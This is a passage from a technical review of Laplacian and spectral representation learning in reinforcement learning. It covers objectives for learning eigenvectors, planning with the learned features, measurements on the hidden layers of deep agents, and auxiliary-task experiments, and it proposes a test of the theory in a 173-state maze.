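These are also orthonormal, and each contributes 0.25, so the total is again 0.5. In general, rotating the features replaces Φ with ΦQ for some orthogonal matrix Q, which leaves both G and the penalty unchanged. The loss therefore has infinitely many best solutions, and the eigenvectors are only one of them.

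Someone who plotted the rotated pair would probably call one feature a detector for the left end and the other a detector for the right end. Neither plot looks like the constant or the slope, although the two pairs span the same functions.

A critic has the same ambiguity, so the theorems about TD learning concern the span of its features, not single units. In a real network, the activation function treats individual units differently from mixtures of units, but none of the theorems gives a reason to expect this to align units with eigenvectors.

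### Decreasing coefficients

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, remove the ambiguity by giving each feature its own coefficient, c_1 > c_2 > … > c_d > 0. The objective becomes

Σ_i c_i (f_i·Lf_i),

with the same orthonormality constraint. Smoothness now matters most for the first feature. With coefficients 2 and 1 on the three-state row, the constant followed by the slope costs 0.5, the reverse order costs 1, and the rotated pair costs 0.75.

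With their default choice, c_i = d − i + 1, the objective is the sum of d ordinary graph drawing problems, one for the first feature, one for the first two, and so on up to all d. Each problem determines only the span of its features, but together they require the first feature to be the smoothest eigenvector, the first two to span the smoothest two, and so on. If the eigenvalues are distinct, only the eigenvectors in order, up to their signs, satisfy all these conditions. The published proof also assumes that the features stay within the span of the d smoothest eigenvectors, and Wang and colleagues checked that this was nearly true throughout training.

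The accuracy measure was the absolute cosine similarity between each learned feature and the eigenvector with the same index, averaged over ten features and three runs. The test environments were two grid worlds and two continuous navigation tasks, again with a uniformly random policy.

| Environment and input | Graph drawing objective | Generalised objective |
|---|---|---|
| GridRoom, coordinates | 0.239 | 0.991 |
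| GridRoom, images | 0.310 | 0.985 |
| GridMaze, coordinates | 0.220 | 0.962 |
| GridMaze, images | 0.229 | 0.984 |
| PointRoom, coordinates | 0.239 | 0.963 |
| PointMaze, coordinates | 0.255 | 0.779 |

The low scores in the middle column are about what features with the correct span would get. Ten features that span exactly the right ten eigenvectors in a random rotation score about 0.26 on average, whereas ten random features in a grid of 300 states would score about 0.05. So training on the original objective probably produced the correct span, with nothing to fix the rotation. An experimenter who compared a critic's units with eigenvectors one at a time could likewise conclude that the critic had learned no spectral structure, even if its features spanned the eigenvectors exactly.

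The individual eigenvectors matter for some uses, such as discovering options, which are behaviours that an agent follows for several steps until a stopping condition is met. In a method by Machado and colleagues, the agent learns an option by collecting the artificial reward f_i(s') − f_i(s), which leads it toward states where feature i is high. A second option uses the same reward with the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues trained such options on both sets of learned features. Options from the generalised objective ran for very different lengths of time, so some carried the agent across the environment and others had it explore nearby. Options from the rotated features were all similarly short, and agents that used them typically took more steps to reach distant rooms.

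### Stop-gradients and dual variables

*Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) found that the generalised objective still depends heavily on the penalty size, b, and that the best b varies between environments. Earlier work had tuned b by comparing the learned features with the true eigenvectors, which is impossible in environments where the method is needed because the true eigenvectors are unknown.

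A finite penalty also leaves the constraints slightly violated. For example, with b = 2, the slope feature of the three-state row converges to 94% of its correct length, because shortening a feature also makes it smoother. Gomez and colleagues prove that such violations occur wherever training converges, and use this to explain why training may end at a rotation. But a violation alone doesn't imply a rotation, since the feature in this example has the wrong length but the right direction. Their experiments are better evidence that the directions can also be wrong.

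Their alternative is the augmented Lagrangian objective. Write e_jk for the orthonormality error between features j and k, with k ≤ j:

e_jk = f_j·[f_k] − δ_jk.

The square brackets denote a stop-gradient, as in the TD target, so training treats f_k as a constant there. The dot stands for the average over states. The objective is

Σ_i f_i·Lf_i + Σ_{k≤j} β_jk e_jk + b Σ_{k≤j} e_jk².

The features minimise it while the numbers β_jk, called dual variables, maximise it. Training repeats five steps:

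1. Draw transitions and independent states from stored experience.
2. Compute the d outputs of the network for these states, and use them to estimate the smoothness term and the errors e_jk.
3. Change the network's weights to lower the objective. The loss gradient for output i is 2Lf_i + Σ_{k≤i} (β_ik + 2b e_ik)f_k, so an overlap between two outputs puts pressure only on the later one.
4. Add a small multiple of e_jk to each β_jk.
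5. Increase b.

At the end, −β_ii/2 is the estimate of the i-th Laplacian eigenvalue.

The dual variables stop changing only when every error is zero, so the features are exactly orthonormal at equilibrium. The first feature then satisfies 2Lf_1 = −β_11f_1, so it is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue −β_11/2. The second feature satisfies 2Lf_2 = −β_22f_2 − β_21f_1. Since L is symmetric and f_1 is an eigenvector orthogonal to f_2, Lf_2 has no component along f_1. Thus β_21 is zero, and f_2 is also an eigenvector. The same argument applies in turn to the remaining features, up to f_d.

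The rotated pair on the three-state row fails at the first step, because applying L to (1.57, 0.71, −0.16) gives (0.43, 0, −0.43), which is not a multiple of the original vector. Pressure from the second feature could balance this difference without stop-gradients, but with them the first feature must keep changing. Once the features have settled on the constant and the slope, β_11 is 0 and β_22 is −1, which gives the correct eigenvalues of 0 and 0.5.

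Eigenvectors in the wrong order, or a set that skips some, are also equilibria. Gomez and colleagues prove that these are unstable and that the ordered, smoothest eigenvectors are stable if all eigenvalues are distinct and b is greater than 2. Le Lan and colleagues have a similar result for critics, but it concerns spans rather than individual eigenvectors. The proof for the augmented Lagrangian treats each feature as a free vector. In a network, the outputs share weights, so a change meant for a later output can still disturb an earlier one.

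Gomez and colleagues compared the augmented Lagrangian with the generalised objective by training networks with three layers of 256 units to output 11 eigenvectors, using 60 seeds. For the main comparison, they chose settings for both methods on three grid worlds, then kept those settings for 12 grid worlds of different sizes and layouts. The data for each of the 12 were a million transitions from a uniformly random policy. With coordinates as input, the generalised objective failed completely in the two smallest mazes and partly in the two largest environments. The augmented Lagrangian came close to the true eigenvectors in all but one environment, and its advantage over the generalised objective was statistically significant in 9 of the 12.

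The exception was GridRoomSym-4. If the name refers to a symmetric arrangement of rooms, repeated eigenvalues could be the reason. Eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue can be combined linearly to form other eigenvectors, so neither the theorem nor a comparison with one particular set of eigenvectors applies.

The dual variables also gave more accurate eigenvalues than estimating each one from how much the learned feature changes per step, but they made no visible difference to the eigenvectors. In ablation tests on one maze, increasing b during training was important, and the stop-gradients helped most when b stayed fixed.

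### When nearby features mean distant states

Wu and colleagues used their features to guide agents toward a goal by adding a reward for reducing the straight-line distance between the feature vectors of the current state and the goal. In mazes, and in continuous tasks with a simulated ball or four-legged robot, agents learned faster with this mixed reward than with the goal reward alone or with distances in raw coordinates, which ignore walls. Rotating the features leaves these distances unchanged, so the features only had to span the right subspace.

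Distances between Laplacian feature vectors can be wrong even when every eigenvector is exact. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports mazes in which a state closer to the goal had a feature vector farther from the goal's. The feature distance rose along some stretches of paths toward a goal, so an added reward based on that distance would have discouraged the agent from moving toward the goal there.

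A row of four states, built like the three-state row, is enough to produce the problem. The next table gives squared feature distances from the left end, computed without the constant eigenvector.

| Features | To the second state | To the third | To the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two smoothest eigenvectors, plain | 4.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| All three eigenvectors, plain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two smoothest eigenvectors, scaled | 6.0 | 15.7 | 23.3 |
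| All three eigenvectors, scaled | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Expected steps there and back | 8 | 16 | 24 |

In the first line, the far end appears closer than the third state because the second of the two eigenvectors has the same value at both ends. Adding the remaining eigenvector makes all states equally far apart. This happens in any environment with symmetric dynamics, because the complete set of eigenvectors forms an orthogonal matrix, and any two rows of such a matrix are the same distance apart. Plain distances therefore carry information about the layout only because the representation leaves out the jagged eigenvectors.

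Dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue, √ℓ_i, corrects this by giving the slow directions more weight. With the full set of eigenvectors, the squared distance between two states is then proportional to their commute time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. Using only a few eigenvectors gives an approximation, but two are enough to get the order right in the four-state row.

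In the 2022 experiments, agents guided by scaled distances reached the same performance in fewer than half as many steps as agents guided by plain distances. Replacing the learned plain features with exact eigenvectors hardly changed the plain-distance agents' results, so the network's errors did not explain their slower learning. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that a single smooth feature could guide the agent better than all ten together, which fits the four-state example.

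Two states with similar feature vectors are not necessarily close in the environment, even if a critic's features are perfectly spectral. Rotating the features preserves the plain distances between states, but the scaling can't be applied after a rotation without knowing which direction belongs to which eigenvalue.

### Planning with the learned eigenvectors

Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) use both advances in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*. Their method, ALPS, learns from a fixed dataset of earlier behaviour and must then reach whatever goal state the experimenter sets. It trains a network with the augmented Lagrangian objective and divides each output by the square root of its estimated eigenvalue. It then clusters the states in the dataset by their scaled features and connects two clusters if the dataset contains enough transitions between them.

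ALPS finds the shortest route through the clusters to a given goal and heads for the centre of the next cluster on it. To choose each action, it proposes several action sequences, simulates them with a learned model of the environment and picks the sequence whose states stay closest to that centre, measured in the scaled features. A second network, trained to imitate the dataset, supplies the initial proposals.

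Shehmar and colleagues first compared ALPS's representation with that of PcLast, a similar planner whose features come from a different loss, after removing ALPS's imitation network, which PcLast lacks. With the whole maze as one cluster, so that success depended entirely on feature distances, ALPS succeeded in 94%, 92% and 91% of attempts in three mazes, against 51%, 30% and 35% for PcLast. On a larger set of simulated robot tasks, they compared the full method with six methods that do not plan with a learned model. The table shows some of the full method's best and worst results, as success rates in percent. "Short paths" means that the dataset contains only short trajectories, which the agent must combine.

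| Task | ALPS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, giant maze, short paths | 98 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, short paths | 92 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short paths | 62 | 3 |
| Ball, maze with teleporters, short paths | 13 | 44 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 2 | 40 |
| Robot arm, cube, drawer and buttons | 26 | 51 |

Most of the gain comes from the route through the clusters. In the large maze with the four-legged robot and short paths, the imitation network alone succeeded 14% of the time. Adding the route raised this to 93%, and then adding the search over actions raised it only to 95%. This is good evidence that the learned features describe the layout well enough to divide a maze into sensible regions.

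A teleporter can drop the agent in a region from which it can never return, but the Laplacian objective treats a transition from s to s' exactly like one from s' to s. Shehmar and colleagues found that the teleporters ended up in the same cluster, so the planner treated them as shortcuts. Earlier sections described this loss of direction in P_sym for small cycles, and here it sends the agent into a trap. ALPS, however, did better than the other methods in some of the teleporter mazes.

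Scenes with two cubes are difficult because the Laplacian describes the joint state of everything in the scene. Two situations in which the arm is moving one cube in the same way can have very different features if the other cube lies elsewhere. Shehmar and colleagues suggest representing the objects separately. The spectral ranking probably adds to the problem. A cube that seldom moves produces functions that change slowly along transitions, and these can take up the top eigenvectors whether or not the cube matters to the task. A critic with truly spectral features would also tend to represent whatever changes slowly.

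### One network for many graphs

All the methods described so far train a new network for each environment. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (Haluška, Solinas and colleagues, 2026) extends the augmented Lagrangian objective to whole families of graphs. One network summarises a sample of a graph's edges as a vector. A second uses that vector to output a Laplacian representation for each node, and a third predicts the dual variables. The trained system can handle graphs it was not trained on.

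They measured the probability that a randomly chosen pair of connected nodes had closer representations than a randomly chosen unconnected pair, where chance is 0.5. This probability was 0.993 for random trees with 10 nodes and 0.953 for trees with 20. For scale-free graphs, in which a few hubs have many connections, it fell from 0.980 to 0.847. These scores depend only on distances, which stay the same when the representations are rotated, so they don't show that each output is an eigenvector.

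A network trained on one of these objectives could also serve as a reference for a critic in an environment too large for an exact eigendecomposition. An experimenter could train the network on the critic's own transitions and measure the subspace distance between the two sets of features. The reference would describe the symmetrised chain, weighted by how often each state appears in the data, and the network's errors would limit the comparison. Training the network several times and comparing the results would expose some of these errors, but not those that every run shares.

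## Measurements on the hidden layers of deep agents

A direct test of the spectral theory on a deep agent would compute the top eigenvectors of P^π for the agent's policy and compare their span with that of the critic's last hidden layer. A limited literature search found no such comparison for a large critic trained on reward, though one may exist. The other evidence on trained agents is indirect. Researchers have measured how similar the features of successive states are, how closely the features follow the value function, how far an update at one state spreads to others, and how many directions the features occupy. These measures are practical for Atari games because they don't require computing eigenvectors, but for the same reason, each result has several possible explanations.

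The closest work to a direct comparison is Lyle and Rowland's four-room simulation, in which a feature with trained readouts first resembled a smooth eigenvector and later a jagged one. That critic used tabular features, not a deep network. Eigenvector plots from deep networks can also be misleading. In their 2017 paper, Machado and colleagues trained a network on pixels to predict successor features, the discounted sums of its own learned features. They then stored the network's predictions while the agent walked at random, and decomposed them. The eigenvectors came from this decomposition, not from single hidden units, and the network was not trained on reward. It also needed an additional loss, because a network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the successor loss.

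### Distances between successive states

Wang (2020), in *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, trained Deep Q-Networks on small grid worlds and measured several properties of one hidden layer. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the study to more agents and to Atari. (This is Han Wang, not the Wang of the Laplacian objectives in the previous section.)

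The main environment is a maze with 173 free cells. The network receives a 15-by-15-pixel image that shows the agent and the walls but not the goal, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Two convolutional layers feed into a layer of 32 features. In the main experiments, another nonlinear network computes the action values from these features, so the measured layer is not the last hidden layer, which is the one the theorems describe.

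One of the measures is dynamics awareness, which compares two average distances:

dynamics awareness = 1 − (distance from a state's features to its successor's) / (distance from a state's features to a random state's).

A score of 0 means successive states are no more alike than random pairs. In the maze, training raised the score well above that of an untrained network. Wang and colleagues then examined Rainbow, a stronger relative of Deep Q-Network, after 200 million frames of training on each of three Atari games. The score rose in Freeway but fell sharply in Breakout and Space Invaders. The untrained networks had already scored fairly high in those two games, since even random weights give similar features to frames that look alike. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the maze's walls and Freeway's traffic behave the same whatever the agent does, whereas a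 good agent in Breakout or Space Invaders gradually destroys the objects on the screen.

Dynamics awareness is closely related to the spectrum. If it used squared distances and transitions from a stationary reversible chain, it would equal the average eigenvalue of the features, weighted by how much they vary along each non-constant eigenvector. It should therefore rise when features move toward the top eigenvectors. Its falls in Breakout and Space Invaders are only weak evidence against the spectral account, because Wang and colleagues define the measure on transitions from a random policy, while the theorems concern the agent's own policy.

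A rise in dynamics awareness is even harder to interpret. On the three-state row, the slope (1, 0, −1) has a dynamics awareness of 0.25, and so does any other feature that rises or falls steadily along the row, including the value function for a reward on the right. One would therefore expect the increase in the maze whether the features described the layout or had become copies of V^π.

The measure may also vary little with how the agent is trained. *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022) compares agents that combine reinforcement learning with different self-supervised losses and reports that most of them converge to similar levels of dynamics awareness, orthogonality and diversity.

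### Features that follow the value function

Wang's thesis measures more directly whether features reflect layout or reward. For every pair of states, Wang computes the distance between their features and the difference between their values, and defines specialisation as the correlation between these two quantities. If every feature is a multiple of V^π, the correlation is 1.

Wang trained agents on one goal, then froze their features and trained a new value network on them for a different goal. For agents without auxiliary tasks, specialisation was high for the original goal and dropped significantly for a distant one. The same happened in Picky Eater, a four-room environment with red and green fruit. The original task rewards green fruit and penalises red, and the new task does the opposite. The two colours play the same role in the environment, so features that described only the environment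 should fit both value functions about equally well.

This is some of the best available evidence that the reward affects a deep critic's features, but it has two weaknesses. The policy of an agent that has learned to collect green fruit treats the colours differently, so features of its P^π would also differ between them. And when transfer fails, the new value function is itself poor, so a low correlation may be weak evidence about the features. Wang also warns that the measure may depend on the size of the value network's weights.

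The three-state row shows why moving the reward helps. The next table compares a critic whose features are the top two eigenvectors with one whose only feature is V^π. The policy is the same random walk throughout, and γ = 0.9.

| Features | Dynamics awareness, reward on the right | Dynamics awareness, reward in the middle | Specialisation, reward on the right | Specialisation, reward in the middle |
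|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and slope | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | −1 |
| V^π only | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is on the right, a feature that encodes only position also tracks value, so the two critics look similar. When the reward is in the middle, the ends have equal values but are far apart along the slope, and both measures distinguish the critics.

The activation function can matter as much as anything in the theory. Wang and colleagues compared ReLU with the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which spreads each feature over 20 bins and leaves most of them at zero. They measured diversity, which is low when states with similar values also have similar features. Every FTA network had higher diversity than every ReLU network. When they added auxiliary heads that predicted the values of five other goals, dynamics awareness rose in the ReLU networks and fell in the FTA networks.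 The spectral theorems, which contain no activation function, do not predict these opposite effects.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents with a linear readout, which matches the theorems better. They trained the features on one goal, froze them, and learned only a new readout for another goal. Even with the best auxiliary task, these agents did not outperform agents that learned the new task from scratch. If the features had spanned the maze's smoothest eigenvectors, a linear readout should have produced at least a rough value function for many new goals. But a rough value function may not be good enough to choose actions, so this result is only weak evidence against the features encoding the maze's layout.

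Another way to look for layout in frozen features is to fit a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a chosen quantity from them. Wang fitted probes to predict the agent's coordinates. They did worse on features from a network that also had to reconstruct its input than on features from a network without an auxiliary task. But the agent is the only blue pixel in the maze, so a linear probe on the raw picture could recover the coordinates exactly. A successful probe on a hidden layer may therefore show only that the network has kept this information.

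Wang and colleagues note that researchers most often study learned representations by visualising them. In a thesis, Wang objects that this lets people see what they want in the data. The table above illustrates the problem for plots that group states with similar features. When value rises steadily along a path, these plots group neighbouring states in the same way whether the features encode position or value.

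### How far an update spreads

Lyle and colleagues measured interference, the effect of training on one state on the predictions for others. They took a set of transitions from a trained agent, updated the network on each transition i alone, and recorded the change in its prediction for every state j. These changes form the i-th row of a matrix whose approximate rank is called the update rank. In a table of values, each update changes only one entry, so the matrix is diagonal and has full rank. In a network with a single weight, all rows are proportional to each other, so the rank is 1.

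Deep Q-Networks trained on Atari games started with a low update rank. In games with frequent rewards, the rank rose significantly within about five million frames, and the update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. Without reward, the rank stayed low. C51, which predicts the distribution of returns, gave similar results.

Lyle and colleagues attribute the increase to the jagged early TD targets that frequent rewards produce. In a supporting experiment, they trained networks on rapidly varying functions before fine-tuning them on a value function. The networks then predicted poorly for states between the training states.

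These results fit badly with a critic whose features consist of a few smooth eigenvectors. If only the readout learned, the update rank could not exceed the number of features, and an update at one state would also change the values of neighbouring states. But all the layers learn in these agents, and the optimiser's momentum also affects the matrix. The rank also does not identify the directions involved. On the three-state row, a critic with the constant and the slope as features has the same readout-only update rank as one with the slope and the third eigenvector.

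The low rank without reward is also ambiguous. In theory, many frozen heads with nothing to predict would make the features smooth, while a single solved readout would leave them unchanged. Both cases can produce a low update rank, and the untrained networks also had one, so the experiment does not show whether the features changed.

In a second set of experiments, Lyle and colleagues compared critics with actors, the networks that choose actions. They trained agents on ten levels of each game in ProcGen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. They used two algorithms, PPO, in which the actor and critic share hidden layers, and DAAC, in which the two are separate and the critic learns only from TD errors. The DAAC critic had the highest update rank in every game, at least early in training. Because policy training also shapes the shared layers of a PPO agent, one should not expect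 their features to resemble those of a separate critic.

Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks to reproduce the outputs of finished Atari agents, a method called distillation. Networks trained to copy the action values chose actions more consistently than the original agents when the researchers added noise to the input or blended two screens. The originals and their copies represent roughly the same value function on the training data but generalise differently. This is an example, in deep networks, of the earlier point that good value predictions do not determine the features.

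### Rank and orthogonality

Feature rank is the number of directions that the last hidden layer uses to a noticeable degree. Lyle tracks it alongside performance in Atari agents, in a study of how networks lose the ability to fit new targets during training. Low feature rank is compatible with both readings of a critic. If all the features are multiples of V^π, the rank is 1. But in the earlier example of two features under frozen heads, the span was almost exactly right at t = 5 and the larger singular value was 11 times the smaller, so a measure that ignored singular values below a tenth of the largest would also give a rank of 1.

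Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, study rank in networks that learn to approximate the successor representation, so that one network can be used with many rewards. In a four-room environment, they found that the effective rank of the successor representation fell when the agent repeated each action several times or when the discount rose. Larger networks did not reliably perform better. They attribute this to jagged components that are hard to predict and whose errors spread through the TD targets. They see a parallel with the results of Lyle and colleagues on value functions. But these networks train on transitions and not on one reward, so smooth features in them would not imply smooth features in an ordinary critic.

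The constant eigenvector can dominate measures such as stable rank, which Azad and colleagues use. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the three-state row, the successor representation has a stable rank of 1.04 at γ = 0.9 and 1.0004 at γ = 0.99, which makes it look almost one-dimensional. Without the constant eigenvector, the stable rank is 1.14 and 1.11, so the discount has little effect on the part that distinguishes states.

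Wang and colleagues define orthogonality as 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the feature vectors of different states. Training increased it significantly in their Rainbow agents. This is evidence against the simplest reward-only critic, in which every feature is a multiple of V^π, because all states' feature vectors would then be parallel and orthogonality would be 0. It isn't evidence for smooth eigenvectors either, since orthogonality is highest when each state has a feature of its own. Together with the rising update rank, the increase suggests that deep agents in at least some games learn to treat states more separately, which neither reading predicts.

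### A test in a maze of 173 states

The maze of Wang and colleagues is small enough for a direct test but still presents the network with pictures. A convincing experiment could start with a fixed policy, which removes one complication:

1. Let the agent choose moves uniformly at random, and let no cell end the episode. P^π is then symmetric, and anyone can write it down from the map.
2. Place a reward in one cell. Train a convolutional critic by TD to predict the value of the random policy, with ten features in its last hidden layer and a linear readout.
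3. Run all 173 pictures through the network, which gives a matrix with 173 rows and ten columns. Subtract each column's mean to remove the constant vector.
4. Compute the subspace distance between this matrix and the ten smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of P^π, after checking that there is a clear gap between the tenth eigenvalue and the next.
5. Move the reward to another cell, train again from the same initial weights, and repeat for many cells and many initialisations.

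The last layer must be narrow for the distance to be informative. If the critic had 256 features, they could span every function on the 173 states, and the distance would be zero whatever the network had learned. With ten features, a random subspace has a distance of about 0.94.

The most important baseline is an untrained copy of each network. Convolutional layers blend neighbouring pixels, which in this maze are usually neighbouring states, so the features may be smooth before training starts. The raw images aren't biased towards smooth functions, because only the agent's pixel moves and every pair of images therefore differs by the same amount. So if the untrained network's features are closer to the eigenvectors than chance, the architecture is responsible.

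V^π is a third baseline because it is partly smooth. If training only replaced one of ten directions with V^π, the distance could fall by at most 0.1, so a larger fall would need another explanation. The experimenter should also remove V^π from the features and check whether the remaining directions have moved closer to the eigenvectors. Machado and colleagues show that in a four-room grid the first eigenvectors differ most between diagonally opposite corners, so a reward in a corner would probably produce a V^π that resembles them and make this check harder. The reward positions should therefore include central cells.

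Two further controls would help identify the cause of any match. One is to train the same network to reproduce V^π directly, without TD targets. The other is to assign pictures to cells at random, so that adjacent cells no longer look alike but the transitions stay the same.

| Result | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Wherever the reward is, the critics end with nearly the same span, much closer to the eigenvectors than before training, even with V^π removed | TD learning produces features of the layout |
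| Each critic gains its own V^π, and its other directions are no closer to the eigenvectors than before | Features of the reward, with the rest left over from initialisation |
| The distance falls as much in networks trained directly on V^π | The value function or the architecture produces the match, not TD targets |
| The distance falls with the ordinary pictures but not with the shuffled ones | The match depends on neighbouring cells looking alike |

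The theory for a single reward predicts the second result. The first result would be surprising, and would suggest that shared weights or noisy updates produce some of the effect that, in the theorems, comes from having many cumulants.

The same procedure can then be applied to an agent that learns its own policy. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would read the policy off the network and recompute P^π. With the maze agents' exploration rate of 0.1, the preferred action has probability 0.925 and each of the other three has 0.025. Such a policy is usually far from reversible, so the experimenter has to keep complex pairs of eigenvectors together in the comparison. The comparison should also include the top left singular vectors of the successor representation, which *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses as a family of features. If the goal ends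 the episode, the experimenter should leave the goal's row and column out of P^π.

Moving the goal changes both the reward and the policy. To separate these effects, an experimenter could freeze a trained policy, keep ending episodes at its original goal, and train new critics to predict rewards placed elsewhere in the maze. If the new critics' features still matched the eigenvectors of the policy's transition matrix, P^π, the reward would affect the features only by changing P^π.

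## Experiments that change the training tasks or the reward

Most tests of the spectral theory in deep agents are indirect. Researchers change what a network has to predict, or how the reward enters training, and then compare scores. If many random cumulants push features toward the top eigenvectors, and those eigenvectors help an agent learn, then adding random cumulants should raise its score. But a higher score is weak evidence that the cumulants pushed features toward those eigenvectors, because extra predictions can help an agent for unrelated reasons.

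### Random cumulants in Atari games

The case for extra predictions is clearest when reward is rare. Until the agent finds reward, its critic trains on targets near zero, and in theory its features either shrink or stop changing. Lyle and Rowland used their analysis to choose auxiliary tasks for deep agents in sparse-reward environments, and Le Lan and colleagues cite random cumulants as effective in such environments.

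At least three other explanations could account for the same benefit. Without reward, the extra heads supply most of the gradient that reaches the hidden layers, so almost any varied target would train those layers. Fitting many different targets also requires features that span many directions, and a network with high feature rank may fit new targets more easily later, whichever directions its features span. The extra targets may also act as a regulariser by preventing the network from fitting all its features to the current value function, a tendency that Dabney and colleagues consider a weakness of deep agents.

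An experimenter could help separate these explanations from the spectral one with a control that keeps the random cumulants but sets their discount to zero and rescales the targets to their earlier size. The heads would then predict the random signals themselves instead of their discounted sums. In the resting-point condition, Ψ becomes the identity and the transitions drop out, but the network still has many varied targets to fit. If the score stayed the same, the eigenvectors of P^π would not be needed to explain the benefit. If it fell, predicting the future would matter in some way, but the experimenter would still have to measure whether the features had moved toward the eigenvectors.

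Tang and Munos tested random value prediction on 15 Atari games on which Deep Q-Network (DQN) already performs reasonably well. For the random reward, they used a randomly initialised network's output for each screen and action. Over three seeds, they compared DQN with its usual learning rate of 0.00025, DQN with a tuned rate of 0.0001, and DQN with random rewards as auxiliary tasks. The auxiliary tasks raised the median human-normalised score only marginally above that of the tuned baseline.

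A gain this small is very weak evidence with only three seeds. Tang and Munos also tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 random rewards and found 16 slightly better than the rest. Picking the best of four settings can by itself produce a small advantage. The theory gives no reason to expect 16 to beat 256, since more independent rewards bring RRᵀ closer to the identity. However, more heads may leave less capacity in the shared layers for the main task.

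A marginal gain in this experiment is also poor evidence against the theorem, which may be true but not apply to these agents. The experiment departs from the theorem's setting in two ways. A random network tends to give similar rewards to similar screens, so RRᵀ need not approach the identity however many rewards the agent predicts. Each head is also usually a small nonlinear network on top of the convolutional layers, so the features the heads share are not the last hidden layer.

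### Pre-training before the agent sees a reward

Le Lan and colleagues trained a network on auxiliary tasks before showing it any reward. They used a fixed dataset from a uniformly random policy to train it to predict the values of 40 cumulants in Four Rooms or 80 in Mountain Car. They then replaced the prediction heads with a single new head for action values and trained the whole network as a DQN on the real task, which gives a reward only for reaching the goal. They compared four kinds of cumulant.

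| Name | Cumulants | Use of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| ExactSVD | top right singular vectors of the successor representation | direct |
| Normal | independent Gaussian numbers | none |
| RNI | learned indicators, each active in about 15% of states | none |
| CCR | clusters of states in a learned feature space | indirect |

For CCR, a separate network learns features by contrastive predictive coding, which trains it to recognise what comes later in the same trajectory. States that tend to follow one another can therefore fall into the same cluster.

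Over 30 seeds, pre-training sped up learning in both environments. ExactSVD and CCR, the two kinds of pre-training that depend on the dynamics, did best, which seems to support the spectral account.

The comparison with an ordinary DQN is weaker evidence, because the pre-trained networks had already been trained for 400,000 updates on 100,000 or 200,000 stored transitions, and some of the gain could come from that experience alone. Comparing the four kinds of pre-trained network with each other is fairer, since they had the same data and number of updates.

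Even so, ExactSVD has an advantage that says little about TD learning. If v_i is the i-th right singular vector of Ψ, then

Ψv_i = σ_i u_i,

where σ_i is the singular value and u_i the left singular vector. The value function of each ExactSVD cumulant is therefore a multiple of one left singular vector, so the network trains directly on the functions that the theory expects Monte Carlo training to find. Its success suggests that these functions are useful to learn, much as the Laplacian objectives do. It doesn't show that TD learning finds them when the targets are less carefully chosen.

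Another difficulty is that the network's last hidden layer has 256 units, while Four Rooms has only about a hundred states, so even random features can usually represent every function on the states. In that case, pre-training cannot help by improving the span of the features, which is what the theorems describe. It could still help by changing the earlier layers, or by making some functions larger in the features than others, since gradient descent on the readout learns the larger ones faster. A subspace distance would not detect either effect. Le Lan and colleagues plotted the norm and approximate rank of the features during pre-training, which are relevant to these rival explanations but do not identify any directions.

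They also prove that Monte Carlo and TD pre-training call for different cumulants. Under their criterion, the top right singular vectors are best for Monte Carlo. For TD, they recommend orthonormal cumulants that span a top invariant subspace of Ψ. The two choices coincide when P^π is symmetric, as it is for a random walk in a grid where bumping into a wall leaves the agent in place. The choices generally differ in Mountain Car, but the experiment there also used singular vectors, so it does not test this distinction.

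The RNI cumulants and much of the protocol come from proto-value networks, a method that Farebrother and colleagues (2023) developed to scale up auxiliary tasks. Le Lan and colleagues describe it as using random binary cumulants and a quantile regression loss that controls how often each one is active. Le Lan and colleagues moved the comparison to two small domains to examine the choice of cumulant more clearly. The name recalls Mahadevan's proto-value functions, but the networks learn from prediction tasks rather than from computed eigenvectors. A good score for a proto-value network is therefore evidence that training on many such tasks produces useful features, but those features would still have to be compared with the eigenvectors.

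### Predicting the next state's features

Self-predictive learning needs no cumulants at all. A network computes the features φ(s) of the current state, and a small model F tries to predict the features of the next one. In the linear case the loss is the average of

‖φ(s)F − [φ(s')]‖²,

where the square brackets again denote a stop-gradient. Tang and colleagues had analysed this loss for symmetric dynamics. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, replace symmetry with the assumption that P^π has a full set of real eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. If F is always optimal for the current features, every invariant subspace spanned by eigenvectors other than the top ones is then unstable. With positive eigenvalues, self-prediction's ranking by squared eigenvalue gives the same order as TD learning's.

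Voelcker and colleagues note that these are the same features as in the theorem for many cumulants, and suggest that random rewards and self-prediction might produce very similar features in practice. They contrast both with reconstruction, in which the network predicts the next observation itself. In the linear model, reconstruction leads to the top left singular vectors of P^π. Earlier work had found these to be the better general-purpose features, so Voelcker and colleagues expected reconstruction to do better when it is the only loss training the features.

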